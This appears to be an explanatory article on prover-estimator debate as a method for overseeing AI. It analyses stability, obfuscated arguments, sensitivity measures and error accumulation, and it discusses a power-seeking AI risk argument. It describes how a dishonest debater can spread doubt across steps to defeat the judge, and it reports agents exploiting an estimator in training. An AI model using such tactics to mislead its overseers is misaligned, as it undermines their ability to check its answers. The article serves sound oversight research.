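Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes the debaters use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

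Soundness holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice can still gain by giving a wrong answer to a particular question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected this was unavoidable, but the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does.

### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

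Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's view much. In a comment on the June 2025 post, Barnes described two ways obfuscation might stop being a serious problem for recursive methods. First, it might be rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters would easily find any flaw, and accept even long, delicate arguments in those cases. Prover-estimator debate does not detect such cases, and whether most true answers have stable arguments is an open question.

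Jacob Pfau, who had commented on a draft of the paper, asked why this was not a larger advance. He suggested Barnes might already have thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, in which case the result should still be news to most other people. Or, he suggested, Barnes might think the theorem's Bob was too inefficient to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that obfuscated arguments had always been a completeness problem. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but in their 2020 post Barnes and Christiano had wanted to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

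Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment. He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. He hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscation.

This exchange predates the July 2026 correction, which extended the completeness guarantee to conjunctions. But Barnes's point about the 2020 examples still holds. When every level is a conjunction of q true subclaims, a correct answer earns 1/q^(d+1). In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has a 1/q^d chance of finding a single flaw by picking subclaims at random. So the new protocol offers no advantage over random checking for the long conjunctive arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano, though it does help when ρ is well below q.

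### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and the estimator. Larger commercial models took the place of the human judge. The debates used QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long, and each began with the claim that a certain answer was correct.

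The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch, with rewards for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

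Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not necessarily produce the intended behaviour when models learn by gradient descent, and they regard this as a structural problem that goes beyond scale. Their results don't establish that, because they used small models and shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments. A prover that can't write relevant subclaims also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, whatever the incentives are. Guan and Hou write that the agents converged on strategies that exploited the estimator, but their prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy.

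The experiment also did not test stability. To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou had the judge check each final subclaim several times and take a majority vote. Repeated checks make the verdict on a subclaim more reliable, but they do not change how sensitive the conclusion is to an error in that verdict.

Stronger models have benefited from a simpler form of debate. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker models. Selecting the proposals that did best in these debates made the answers more accurate on coding, reasoning and formal mathematics tasks. Optimising the critic as well made no clear difference. That result is hard to apply to prover-estimator debate, where the guarantee against wrong answers depends on Bob adapting to Alice.

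## How does stability differ from tolerance of random errors?

ρ limits the damage from the worst possible pattern of errors. Mathematicians who study voting rules and Boolean functions (rules that turn a string of yes-or-no answers into one such answer) more often ask about random errors, and they measure tolerance of these by noise stability. The two measures can disagree completely. By the usual measure of noise, a claim that needs ten subclaims to hold looks almost immune to errors, although its ρ is 10 when the claim is true. For a majority of 66 studies out of 99, with a 10% chance of error in each, the worst correlated errors are about 22,000 times as likely to overturn the result as independent ones.

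### Random answers with random flips

Suppose a rule takes q answers, each set by a fair coin toss. In a second copy of the answers, each one flips independently with a small probability δ. The disagreement rate is the probability that the rule gives different outputs for the two copies, and noise stability is 1 minus twice this rate. (Papers on the subject also use the letter ρ, but for the correlation between the two copies, which is 1 − 2δ.) *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) motivates the measure with elections, where very similar sets of votes should usually produce the same winner.

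Suppose each answer flips independently with probability δ = 10%. A rule that depends on only one answer then has a disagreement rate of 10%. Parity, which is true when an odd number of answers are true, has a much higher rate. Its output changes whenever an odd number of answers flip, which happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2δ)^q)/2 for q answers. That is 45% for ten answers and practically 50% for 99, at which point the old output barely helps to predict the new one.

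A majority of three has a disagreement rate of 13.6%. With more voters, the rate rises towards arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, or about 20%. Extra voters don't help because random votes are usually close. With q voters, the winning side's lead over an even split is typically around √q/2 votes, while the flips typically shift the count by around √(δq), so both grow in proportion to √q.

The rule that all ten subclaims must hold has a disagreement rate of only 0.13%. This is because the outputs differ only if exactly one copy has ten true answers, and a given copy has ten true answers once in 1,024 tries.

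A related quantity is the influence of an answer, which is the probability that flipping that answer alone changes the output when all the answers are random. A deciding vote has influence 1, and so does every answer under parity. In the conjunction of ten, flipping an answer changes the output only if the other nine are all true, so each answer has influence 1/512. In a majority of 99, each vote has an influence of about 8%.

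### Majority is stablest

A single deciding vote tolerates noise better than majority does, but it ignores all the other votes. It is fairer to compare majority with rules that give no single vote much influence. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that majority is essentially the best of these rules if they are balanced, meaning true for half of all possible inputs. For any flip rate δ and any margin ε > 0, a balanced rule whose influences are all small enough has a disagreement rate of at least arccos(1 − 2δ)/π − ε. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that, among rules with small influences, only those close to a weighted majority come near this bound.

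Balance and low influence are both necessary conditions. A rule decided by a single vote is balanced, but that vote has too much influence. In a conjunction of ten inputs, each input has tiny influence, but the function is far from balanced, and its disagreement rate is less than a hundredth of the rate for majority.

The theorem is of little use for a step with only a few subclaims, because the error term in Mossel and colleagues' bound shrinks very slowly as the influences fall. In a majority vote with nine voters, each vote still has an influence of 27%.

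Majority's tolerance of noise is unusual. In *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000) studied a square grid in which each edge is open or closed with equal probability, and asked whether a path of open edges joins the left side to the right. On a large enough grid, flipping a small fixed fraction of the edges at random makes the old answer almost useless for predicting the new one. They call such rules noise sensitive.

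They also proved that a rule is noise sensitive if the sum of its squared influences tends to zero as the number of answers grows. The converse holds for monotone rules, in which changing an answer from false to true can never make the output false. Majority is monotone and its sum stays near 0.64 as the number of answers grows, so it is not noise sensitive. Parity shows why the converse needs monotone rules, because its influences are as large as they can be, yet it is noise sensitive.

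Among monotone voting rules that give every vote the same influence, the least sensitive to noise are those in which flipping a single vote most often changes the output. Benjamini and colleagues call this paradoxical. It means that how often one flip changes the output is a poor guide to the effect of many flips.

### Averaging over inputs

The noise model averages over all possible sets of answers, but a debate is about one particular set. The conjunction of ten answers looks stable because 1,023 of its 1,024 inputs make it false, and most of those contain several false answers, so a few flips rarely matter. But when Alice honestly defends a true conjunction, all ten answers are true, and flipping each one independently with 10% probability overturns her conclusion 65% of the time.

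For the majority function, averaging can mislead in the opposite direction. About 16% of random inputs to a majority of 99 split 50 to 49, and fewer than one in a thousand has 66 or more true answers. The 20% disagreement rate mostly reflects close votes, so it makes a claim with 66 supporting studies look more vulnerable to random errors than it is. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that majority has high maximum and average block sensitivity but low minimum block sensitivity.

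### Independent errors and the worst errors

Suppose 66 of 99 studies really support a claim and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average, 6.6 of the supporting studies are missed and 3.3 of the other 33 are wrongly counted as supporting, so the count falls by about three. It typically varies by about three either way. Overturning the majority takes a net loss of at least 17, which happens about once in 57,000 cases.

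The errors could instead be correlated. Suppose that 39% of the time, exactly 17 of the 66 supporting studies, chosen at random, are wrong, and the other 61% of the time every answer is correct. Each supporting study is still wrong 10% of the time (0.39 × 17/66), but the majority is now wrong 39% of the time. No other pattern at this error rate makes the majority wrong more often, because ρ is 66/17 and ρε is therefore 39%.

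If only 50 studies support the claim, a net loss of one overturns the result. Independent errors of 10% do this about 45% of the time. Correlated errors can do it every time, even when each study is wrong only 2% of the time. This happens if exactly one of the 50 is wrong each time, and each is equally likely to be wrong.

The table shows how often the output changes when each answer has at most a 10% chance of error. The last two columns start from the correct answers in the first column.

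| Rule and correct answers | Random answers, independent flips | Correct answers, independent errors | Correct answers, worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deciding vote | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of 99, 66 true | about 20% | 0.002% | 39% |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | about 20% | 45% | 100% |
| All ten must hold, all true | 0.13% | 65% | 100% |
| Parity of ten | 45% | 45% | 100% |

The last column applies to prover-estimator debate because Bob chooses the joint distribution. If he gave each of the 66 studies an independent 10% chance of being wrong but denied the claim they support, he would fail the consistency check, because his own distribution would make the claim almost certainly true. A theory that assumed independence would therefore rule out his tactic of spreading the blame across the studies.

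Even for a majority vote of three answers, the error rate depends heavily on the assumptions. Benjamini and colleagues calculate that with random votes and a small flip rate, the output changes about 1.5 times as often as a single vote, so a 1% flip rate changes the output about 1.5% of the time. If all three answers are really true and the errors are independent, the same 1% rate makes the majority wrong only 0.03% of the time. With the worst correlated errors, the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time.

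When there are many answers, flipping each one independently at random makes their parity unpredictable. But if the number of flips is fixed in advance, anyone who knows that number and the old parity can predict the new parity with certainty, even if the positions of the flips are random.

### The family of sensitivity measures

Fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest possible ρ, is one of several measures of how a rule behaves at a particular input. The simplest is sensitivity, the number of answers that would each change the output if flipped alone. At any input, sensitivity is the smallest of these measures, followed in increasing order by block sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, and certificate complexity, which is the size of the smallest certificate.

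| Rule and correct answers | Sensitivity | Block sensitivity | ρ | Certificate complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, 99 true | 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 50 |
| Majority of 99, 66 true | 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 50 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All ten must hold, all true | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All ten must hold, one false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scott Aaronson introduced randomized certificate complexity, the average number of answers a checker has to read when it may choose them at random and may sometimes miss an error. *Randomized query complexity of sabotaged and composed functions* (2016) credits him with showing that it lies between block sensitivity and certificate complexity. Kulkarni and Tal report that it equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor, so ρ also measures how many answers a spot-checker has to read.

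Nisan and Szegedy asked whether a rule's largest block sensitivity over all inputs is always at most some fixed power of its largest sensitivity. This question, the Sensitivity Conjecture, stayed open for almost thirty years, during which the best known bound was exponential.

*Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) proved the conjecture with a short argument about cubes. Each string of n answers is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and two corners are joined if their strings differ in one answer. Huang proved that any set containing more than half of the corners includes one joined to at least √n others in the set. Gotsman and Linial had already shown that this would imply that a rule's sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree of the polynomial that represents it. Block sensitivity is at most the square of that degree, so it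 is at most the fourth power of sensitivity.

Chakraborty and Gál (2026) report in *Nearly Tight Bounds on the Block Number of Boolean Functions* that fractional block sensitivity satisfies the same fourth-power bound up to a constant factor. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether the exponent for block sensitivity could be lowered to 2.

Huang's theorem is of limited use for finding ρ in a particular debate, because it relates the largest sensitivity to the largest ρ, and the two may occur at different inputs. Under majority rule with 66 of 99 studies in favour, for example, the sensitivity is zero but ρ is 3.9. The theorem's bound, the fourth power of the largest sensitivity, is also far too loose for majority. The largest sensitivity there is 50, which puts the bound in the millions, although ρ can never exceed 99.

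For rules that depend only on how many subclaims are true, *On query complexity measures and their relations for symmetric functions* (2021) shows that the largest block sensitivity is at most 1.5 times the largest sensitivity, which is a much tighter bound. Suppose the output of such a rule over 99 subclaims changes when the number of true ones rises from k − 1 to k. When k are true, an error in any one of them changes the output, and when k − 1 are true, an error in any one of the 100 − k false ones does. Since k and 100 − k add up to 100, at least one of them is 50 or more, so moving the threshold can't make a counting rule stable for every set of facts.

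### When random errors are a fair guide

Averaging over random answers makes sense when someone has to choose a rule before knowing the answers, and each answer is about as likely to be true as false, as with election rules. Mossel and colleagues apply their theorem to voters who rank three candidates at random and then settle each pair by a separate vote. Majority produces a consistent ranking about 91% of the time, and with many voters, no rule that treats the two candidates in each pair alike and gives each voter little influence does noticeably better. An honest argument differs because Alice chooses subclaims that support her conclusion.

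Once the correct answers are fixed, independence may be a reasonable assumption for some kinds of error, such as occasional slips by different people checking unrelated questions. Whether the assumption matters depends on the gap between sensitivity and ρ. When errors are rare and independent, two seldom occur together, so the conclusion is wrong with probability about ε times the sensitivity. The worst errors make it wrong with probability ρε. For a true conjunction of ten subclaims, sensitivity and ρ are both 10. If each subclaim has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion is wrong with probability 9.6% under independent errors and 10% under the worst errors, so the independent model is a good guide here even if the errors are correlated.

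Tolerance of random errors is a poor guide to stability when only a combination of errors can overturn the conclusion, as with the 66 studies. Even a small chance of a shared fault can outweigh all the independent errors. If there is a 1% chance that a third of the supporting studies are wrong together, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, more than 500 times as often as with independent errors alone.

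## Why do long chains of reasoning fail the condition?

When a conclusion depends on every step, small doubts about the steps add up, whether or not the doubts are related. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each 95% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That chance falls to 29% if each step is 94% likely to be right, and rises to 44% if each is 96% likely.

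Without independence, the chance for 20 steps at 95% can be anywhere from zero, if exactly one step is always wrong, to 95%, if steps only ever fail together. For steps with error probabilities e₁, …, e_n, the general rules are

P[all steps right] = (1 − e₁) × … × (1 − e_n) if errors are independent,

P[all steps right] ≥ 1 − (e₁ + … + e_n) in every case.

The table applies them to 20 steps.

| Probability that each step is right | Worst case | Independent errors | Errors always together |
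|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.995 |

Being 90% sure of the whole chain requires being about 99.5% sure of each step, and assuming the steps are independent hardly lowers that figure.

### Uncertainty in valid arguments

The second rule is a theorem about valid arguments, those whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. If a claim's uncertainty is defined as one minus its probability, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Suppes first proved this in 1966, and Ernest Adams built a logic of uncertain premises on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013).

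In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) proves the two-premise case with a matchbox. Two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The probability that at least one is false is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the two uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding premises one at a time extends the result to any number.

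The theorem covers only valid arguments. If Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary is at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But in tennis, the same probabilities imply nothing about whether Mary will beat Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With q premises of uncertainty ε each, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most qε. This is the inequality that defines stability with ρ = q, so logicians had the result for conjunctions about sixty years before debate theorists needed it.

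Adams also proved a tighter bound for arguments that do not need every premise. It multiplies each premise's uncertainty by a weight and adds up the results. A premise's weight is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and that the argument cannot lose all at once. An irrelevant premise has a weight of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion needs p and at least one of q and r. The plain sum is 9/11, but the weights are 1, ½, ½ and 0, so the bound falls to 3/11.

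The weights add up to 2, which is also this argument's ρ. In general, each member of a smallest possible sensitive block of k premises has a weight of at least 1/k, so the weights satisfy the constraints of the dual program and their total is an upper bound on ρ. An argument can have a large ρ even if no single step is necessary. For example, if an argument needs at least one step from each of 100 pairs, all 200 steps have a weight of ½ and ρ is 100.

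Extra steps also widen the range in which the conclusion's probability could lie. If each step is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is between 90% and 95% for two steps, but between 50% and 95% for ten. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study the same widening in longer versions of several standard inferences, including modus ponens (from "A" and "if A, then B", infer "B").

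### A proof of 1,024 steps

Any step-by-step proof fits the format of recursive debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split the claim that the whole proof is correct into two subclaims, one for each half, and continue splitting until each claim concerns a single step. For a proof of 1,024 steps, the width is 2 and the depth is 10. If the proof is correct, every split is a true conjunction of two subclaims and has ρ = 2.

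Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. Here that is 2^10, or 1,024 debates. Each debate ends in a human check, and with that many checks a person could have read the entire proof.

Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. The ρ of a true conjunction equals its width q, so with d levels, ρ^d always equals q^d, the number of steps at the bottom. Four parts per claim need five levels and 32 parts need two, but 4^5 and 32^2 are both 1,024.

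Bob can attack the proof by spreading his doubt evenly over its steps. He gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, so a human who checks a step finds his estimate off by only 1/1,024.

A long proof is hard for an honest Alice to defend, but she can easily refute a wrong one if she knows where the flaw is. If Bob insists that the proof is right, he has to claim that both halves are right, then both quarters of the half she pursues, and so on down to the faulty step, where a human judge finds him completely wrong.

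If Bob could always tell which half contained a flaw, ordinary recursive debate would reach an answer in ten rounds with one human check. The other 1,023 checks are needed to protect against flaws that he can't find.

In the comments on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes objected that stability excluded conjunctions and proofs. The 2026 definition allows both, so the objection is now about the number of debates they need, which is roughly one per step. That is no obstacle for an argument with eight steps, but one with a million steps would need about a million debates.

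Mathematicians can have a program such as Lean check a proof for them, but most long chains of reasoning outside mathematics have no such checker.

### Books and court cases

In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every statement in her book but is sure that the book contains a mistake. Edgington uses it to argue that belief comes in degrees. Inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B" adds little uncertainty once, but the uncertainty builds up when the step is repeated. If the book has 1,000 statements, the author can be certain that it contains a mistake and still be 99.9% sure of each statement on average.

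Bob's attack on the proof uses the same probabilities. The author has good reason to be modest, since nearly every long book has mistakes, but Bob can make the same argument against a proof that has none. Most books are less vulnerable than the proof because their main thesis doesn't depend on all 1,000 statements. The claim that the book has no mistakes has ρ = 1,000 if it is true, while the thesis may have a small ρ if several chapters support it separately.

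Legal scholars discuss a related puzzle, the conjunction problem. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence in a negligence case makes it 70% likely that the defendant was careless and 70% likely that the carelessness caused the injury. Both elements pass the test, but if they are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. With a third independent element at 70%, the chance that all three are true is 34%.

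Requiring the whole claim to be more likely than not would also create a problem, because the standard for each element would depend on how finely the law divides the claim. If the elements were independent, a claimant would need to show each of two elements to about 71%, but each of ten to about 93%. The elements of a real case are often related, though. If they all depend on the same witness, they may be true or false together, and the chance that all hold is then close to 70%.

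Prover-estimator debate avoids this puzzle because its consistency check covers all the elements together. If Bob thinks three elements are independent and each 70% likely, his probability for the claim must be near 34% to pass.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a well-known chain of this kind to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. The systems he considers make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. He gives each of his six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The right-hand columns of the table show how the product of these probabilities changes when one or all of them move by ten percentage points.

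| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product if 10 points lower | Product if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
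| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six together | product 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Multiplying the probabilities works even if the premises depend on each other, because each probability takes the earlier premises as given, but the conditional estimates must be good. Changing one estimate by ten percentage points makes little difference, while changing all six by that much in the same direction multiplies or divides the answer by about two and a half to three. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall probability to above 10%.

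At these values, shifting all six premises by ten percentage points moves the product by less than eight. The product is most sensitive, in percentage points, when every premise is nearly certain. Soares, who is far more pessimistic, gives a shorter version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Lowering each by ten points would bring the product down to 54%, a fall of 23 points.

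Soares thinks even 77% is a little low, partly because of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which multiplying many probabilities makes a conclusion look less likely than it is. Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat related premises as independent. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises automatically lowers the result. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

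Limiting confidence in each premise can cause large errors in a long argument. Someone who never goes above 90% would give a conclusion resting on six certain premises a probability of 53%. If the same argument were split into 20 premises, the probability would be 12%.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions must hold. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many conditions. He accepts that his product is a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for that. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledges that this agreement is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to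 keep his numbers consistent.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the conclusion needs every premise and the conditional probabilities are right. Estimates that are too cautious make the product misleadingly low, but this is hard to detect from the individual numbers, which is also why Bob can spread the blame across the steps without being caught. A person who honestly underestimates each probability a little makes the same kind of error, usually with a less extreme result.

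### Errors in long tasks

If a language model gets each step right with probability p and one error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to work out how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. The limit is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks.

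The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, errors are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. To test how models behave, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

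Accuracy fell partly because the models' earlier mistakes remained in the record of past answers. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing that record with one containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well with a long, error-free record, but were still less accurate when it contained mistakes. For such models, one error makes the next more likely, so p^t is too optimistic when p is the initial accuracy.

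Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also add far more numbers in one turn. GPT-5 added up to 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Taking a majority vote over several attempts helped other models only slightly.

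Resisting the influence of old mistakes is different from repairing them, and Sinha and colleagues counted a task as failed after any error, even if the model later fixed it. Repair could help a great deal. Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong but then catches and fixes four in five of its errors. Only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of getting 20 independent steps right rises from 36% to 82%. But if checking also makes the model change one in 20 of its correct steps to wrong ones, that chance falls to 31%, which is worse than without checking.

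*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find on their own. If so, the problem could grow as models improve. The survey also finds that success on long tasks increasingly depends on the system around the model, including how it catches failures and how many agents share the work. For example, a coding agent that runs tests after each change doesn't have to get every change right the first time.

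These results concern how often models make mistakes (ε), whereas ρ measures how much damage mistakes can do. A model that errs once in 10,000 steps has about a 90% chance of writing a 1,024-step proof without an error. But defending the proof in prover-estimator debate still takes on the order of 1,024 debates, because Bob can claim there is a hidden error whether or not the model made one.

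## What happens when the answer lies close to a threshold?

A long proof is unstable because of its form, and Alice may be able to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Instability can also come from the question itself. If a claim needs support from more than half the evidence and only slightly more than half supports it, any argument that depends on the count is a knife-edge argument, meaning it is correct but very small errors can easily overturn it.

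Suppose a claim needs support from a share τ (tau) of the evidence, and a slightly larger share, τ + δ, supports it. The difference δ (delta) is the margin. When there is plenty of evidence, the earlier formula for counting rules, m/(m − k + 1), becomes

ρ ≈ (τ + δ)/δ.

If a claim is false and only a share τ − δ supports it, ρ is about (1 − τ + δ)/δ. A share is always between 0 and 1, so ρ is at most 1/δ in both cases.

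The table compares two ways of checking the claim when the threshold is one half. In the first, Alice lists the pieces of evidence that support her, and Bob checks some of these at random until he has a 95% chance of catching a false claim. In the second, there is no list, so an investigator takes a random sample large enough to estimate the share to within δ with 95% confidence.

| Margin δ | Share in favour | ρ | Checks Bob needs | Sample the investigator needs |
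|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 67% | 4 | 11 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 11 | 32 | 385 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 51 | 152 | about 9,600 |

As the margin δ shrinks, the number of checks Bob needs grows roughly as 1/δ, while the sample the investigator needs grows as 1/δ². Alice's list helps because Bob only has to find one wrong entry, while the investigator has to measure the whole share precisely. At a margin of one percentage point, Bob needs about a sixtieth as many checks as the investigator.

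This advantage shrinks when a debate passes through several close questions. With two levels and ρ = 51 at each, Bob has only about a one in 2,600 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. In prover-estimator debate, even one close step greatly reduces the reward for a correct answer, because a single ρ covers every step. Over six levels, raising ρ from 4 to 51 cuts that reward from 1/16,384 to about 1/900,000,000,000.

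Alice can't make her argument stable by regrouping the evidence. If 50 of 99 studies support her claim, she can sort them by field or by year, but a mistake about any one of the 50 would still leave her without a majority.

### A one-vote lead

In November 2017, the Republican David Yancey appeared to have won a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates by ten votes. A recount then put his Democratic opponent, Shelly Simonds, ahead by one (MPR News, *Random drawing scheduled to break tie in disputed House race*, 2017). A day later a court declared a tie at 11,608 votes each. Control of the chamber probably depended on the seat (PBS, *Democrat recount win could alter power in Virginia’s House*, 2017).

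The court changed the result by counting one more ballot. Courthouse News reports that the voter had filled in the bubbles for both candidates and drawn a line. The voter had chosen Republicans in the statewide races. A Republican official had agreed during the recount to leave the ballot out, but then wrote to the court that he had been "confused" about the guidelines.

If each ballot is a subclaim, Simonds's one-vote lead had a ρ of at least 11,608, because a mistake about any one of her ballots would have erased the lead. Li and colleagues say that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and is highly sensitive to each of them. The recount fits that description, but the seat still had to be filled.

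A large lead can also be fragile if errors come in batches. Gunn (2026) reports in *Ohio district misplaces 2,500 votes, recount leads to different result* that Ohio officials left more than 2,500 ballots out of the results in 2026. Adding them nearly a month after the election reversed the outcome of a state House race.

### A result just below 0.05

Medical researchers often call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The fragility index is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to stop being significant. To compute it, researchers take the group with fewer events, such as deaths, and turn non-events into events one at a time until the p-value reaches 0.05.

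Itaya, Isobe and colleagues (2022) calculated the fragility index for 47 trials in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*. The median index was 4. Among the 22 trials that reported p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the median was 1, and at least a quarter of those trials had an index of 0. An index of 0 means that the result was no longer significant when Itaya and colleagues recalculated it with their own choice of test. The five vaccine trials, which were far larger, had a median of 119.

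A low index implies a high ρ for the claim that the result is significant. Suppose changing the outcomes of any f patients in a group of a would remove significance. Equal weights on all such blocks of f patients add up to a/f, so ρ is at least a/f. For a group of 50 patients, ρ is at least 50 if f is 1 and at least 12.5 if f is 4.

Errors of this size are realistic. *The fragility index*, a survey of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, compares each trial's index with the number of patients the researchers lost contact with before learning their outcomes. In 57.7% of the trials, the index was no larger than that number, so the missing outcomes alone might have changed the verdict.

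Itaya and colleagues warn that a low index does not make a trial untrustworthy, because researchers can still usefully pool its data with data from other trials. A few changed outcomes may move the p-value across 0.05 while hardly altering the estimated effect.

### Restating the question with a gap

One remedy is to ask only about cases that are not close. Complexity theorists call a question with such a restriction a promise problem. Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, define it by two conditions, a promise Q and a property R. An algorithm solves the problem if, for every input x,

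Q(x) implies that the algorithm halts, and that it answers "yes" if and only if R(x).

If an input breaks the promise, any answer is acceptable. Shimon Even and colleagues wanted a definition that suited codebreaking, where an attacker only needs to decrypt properly encrypted messages. A cipher is useless if an algorithm can do that, even if the algorithm produces garbage on every other input and nobody can easily tell which inputs are properly encrypted messages.

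Oded Goldreich's survey *On Promise Problems* (2005) describes how theorists later used "gap problems", a type of promise problem, to study approximation. A gap version of the majority question could be:

- The answer is yes if at least 55% of the studies support the claim.
- The answer is no if at most 45% do.
- The promise is that the share does not lie between these values.

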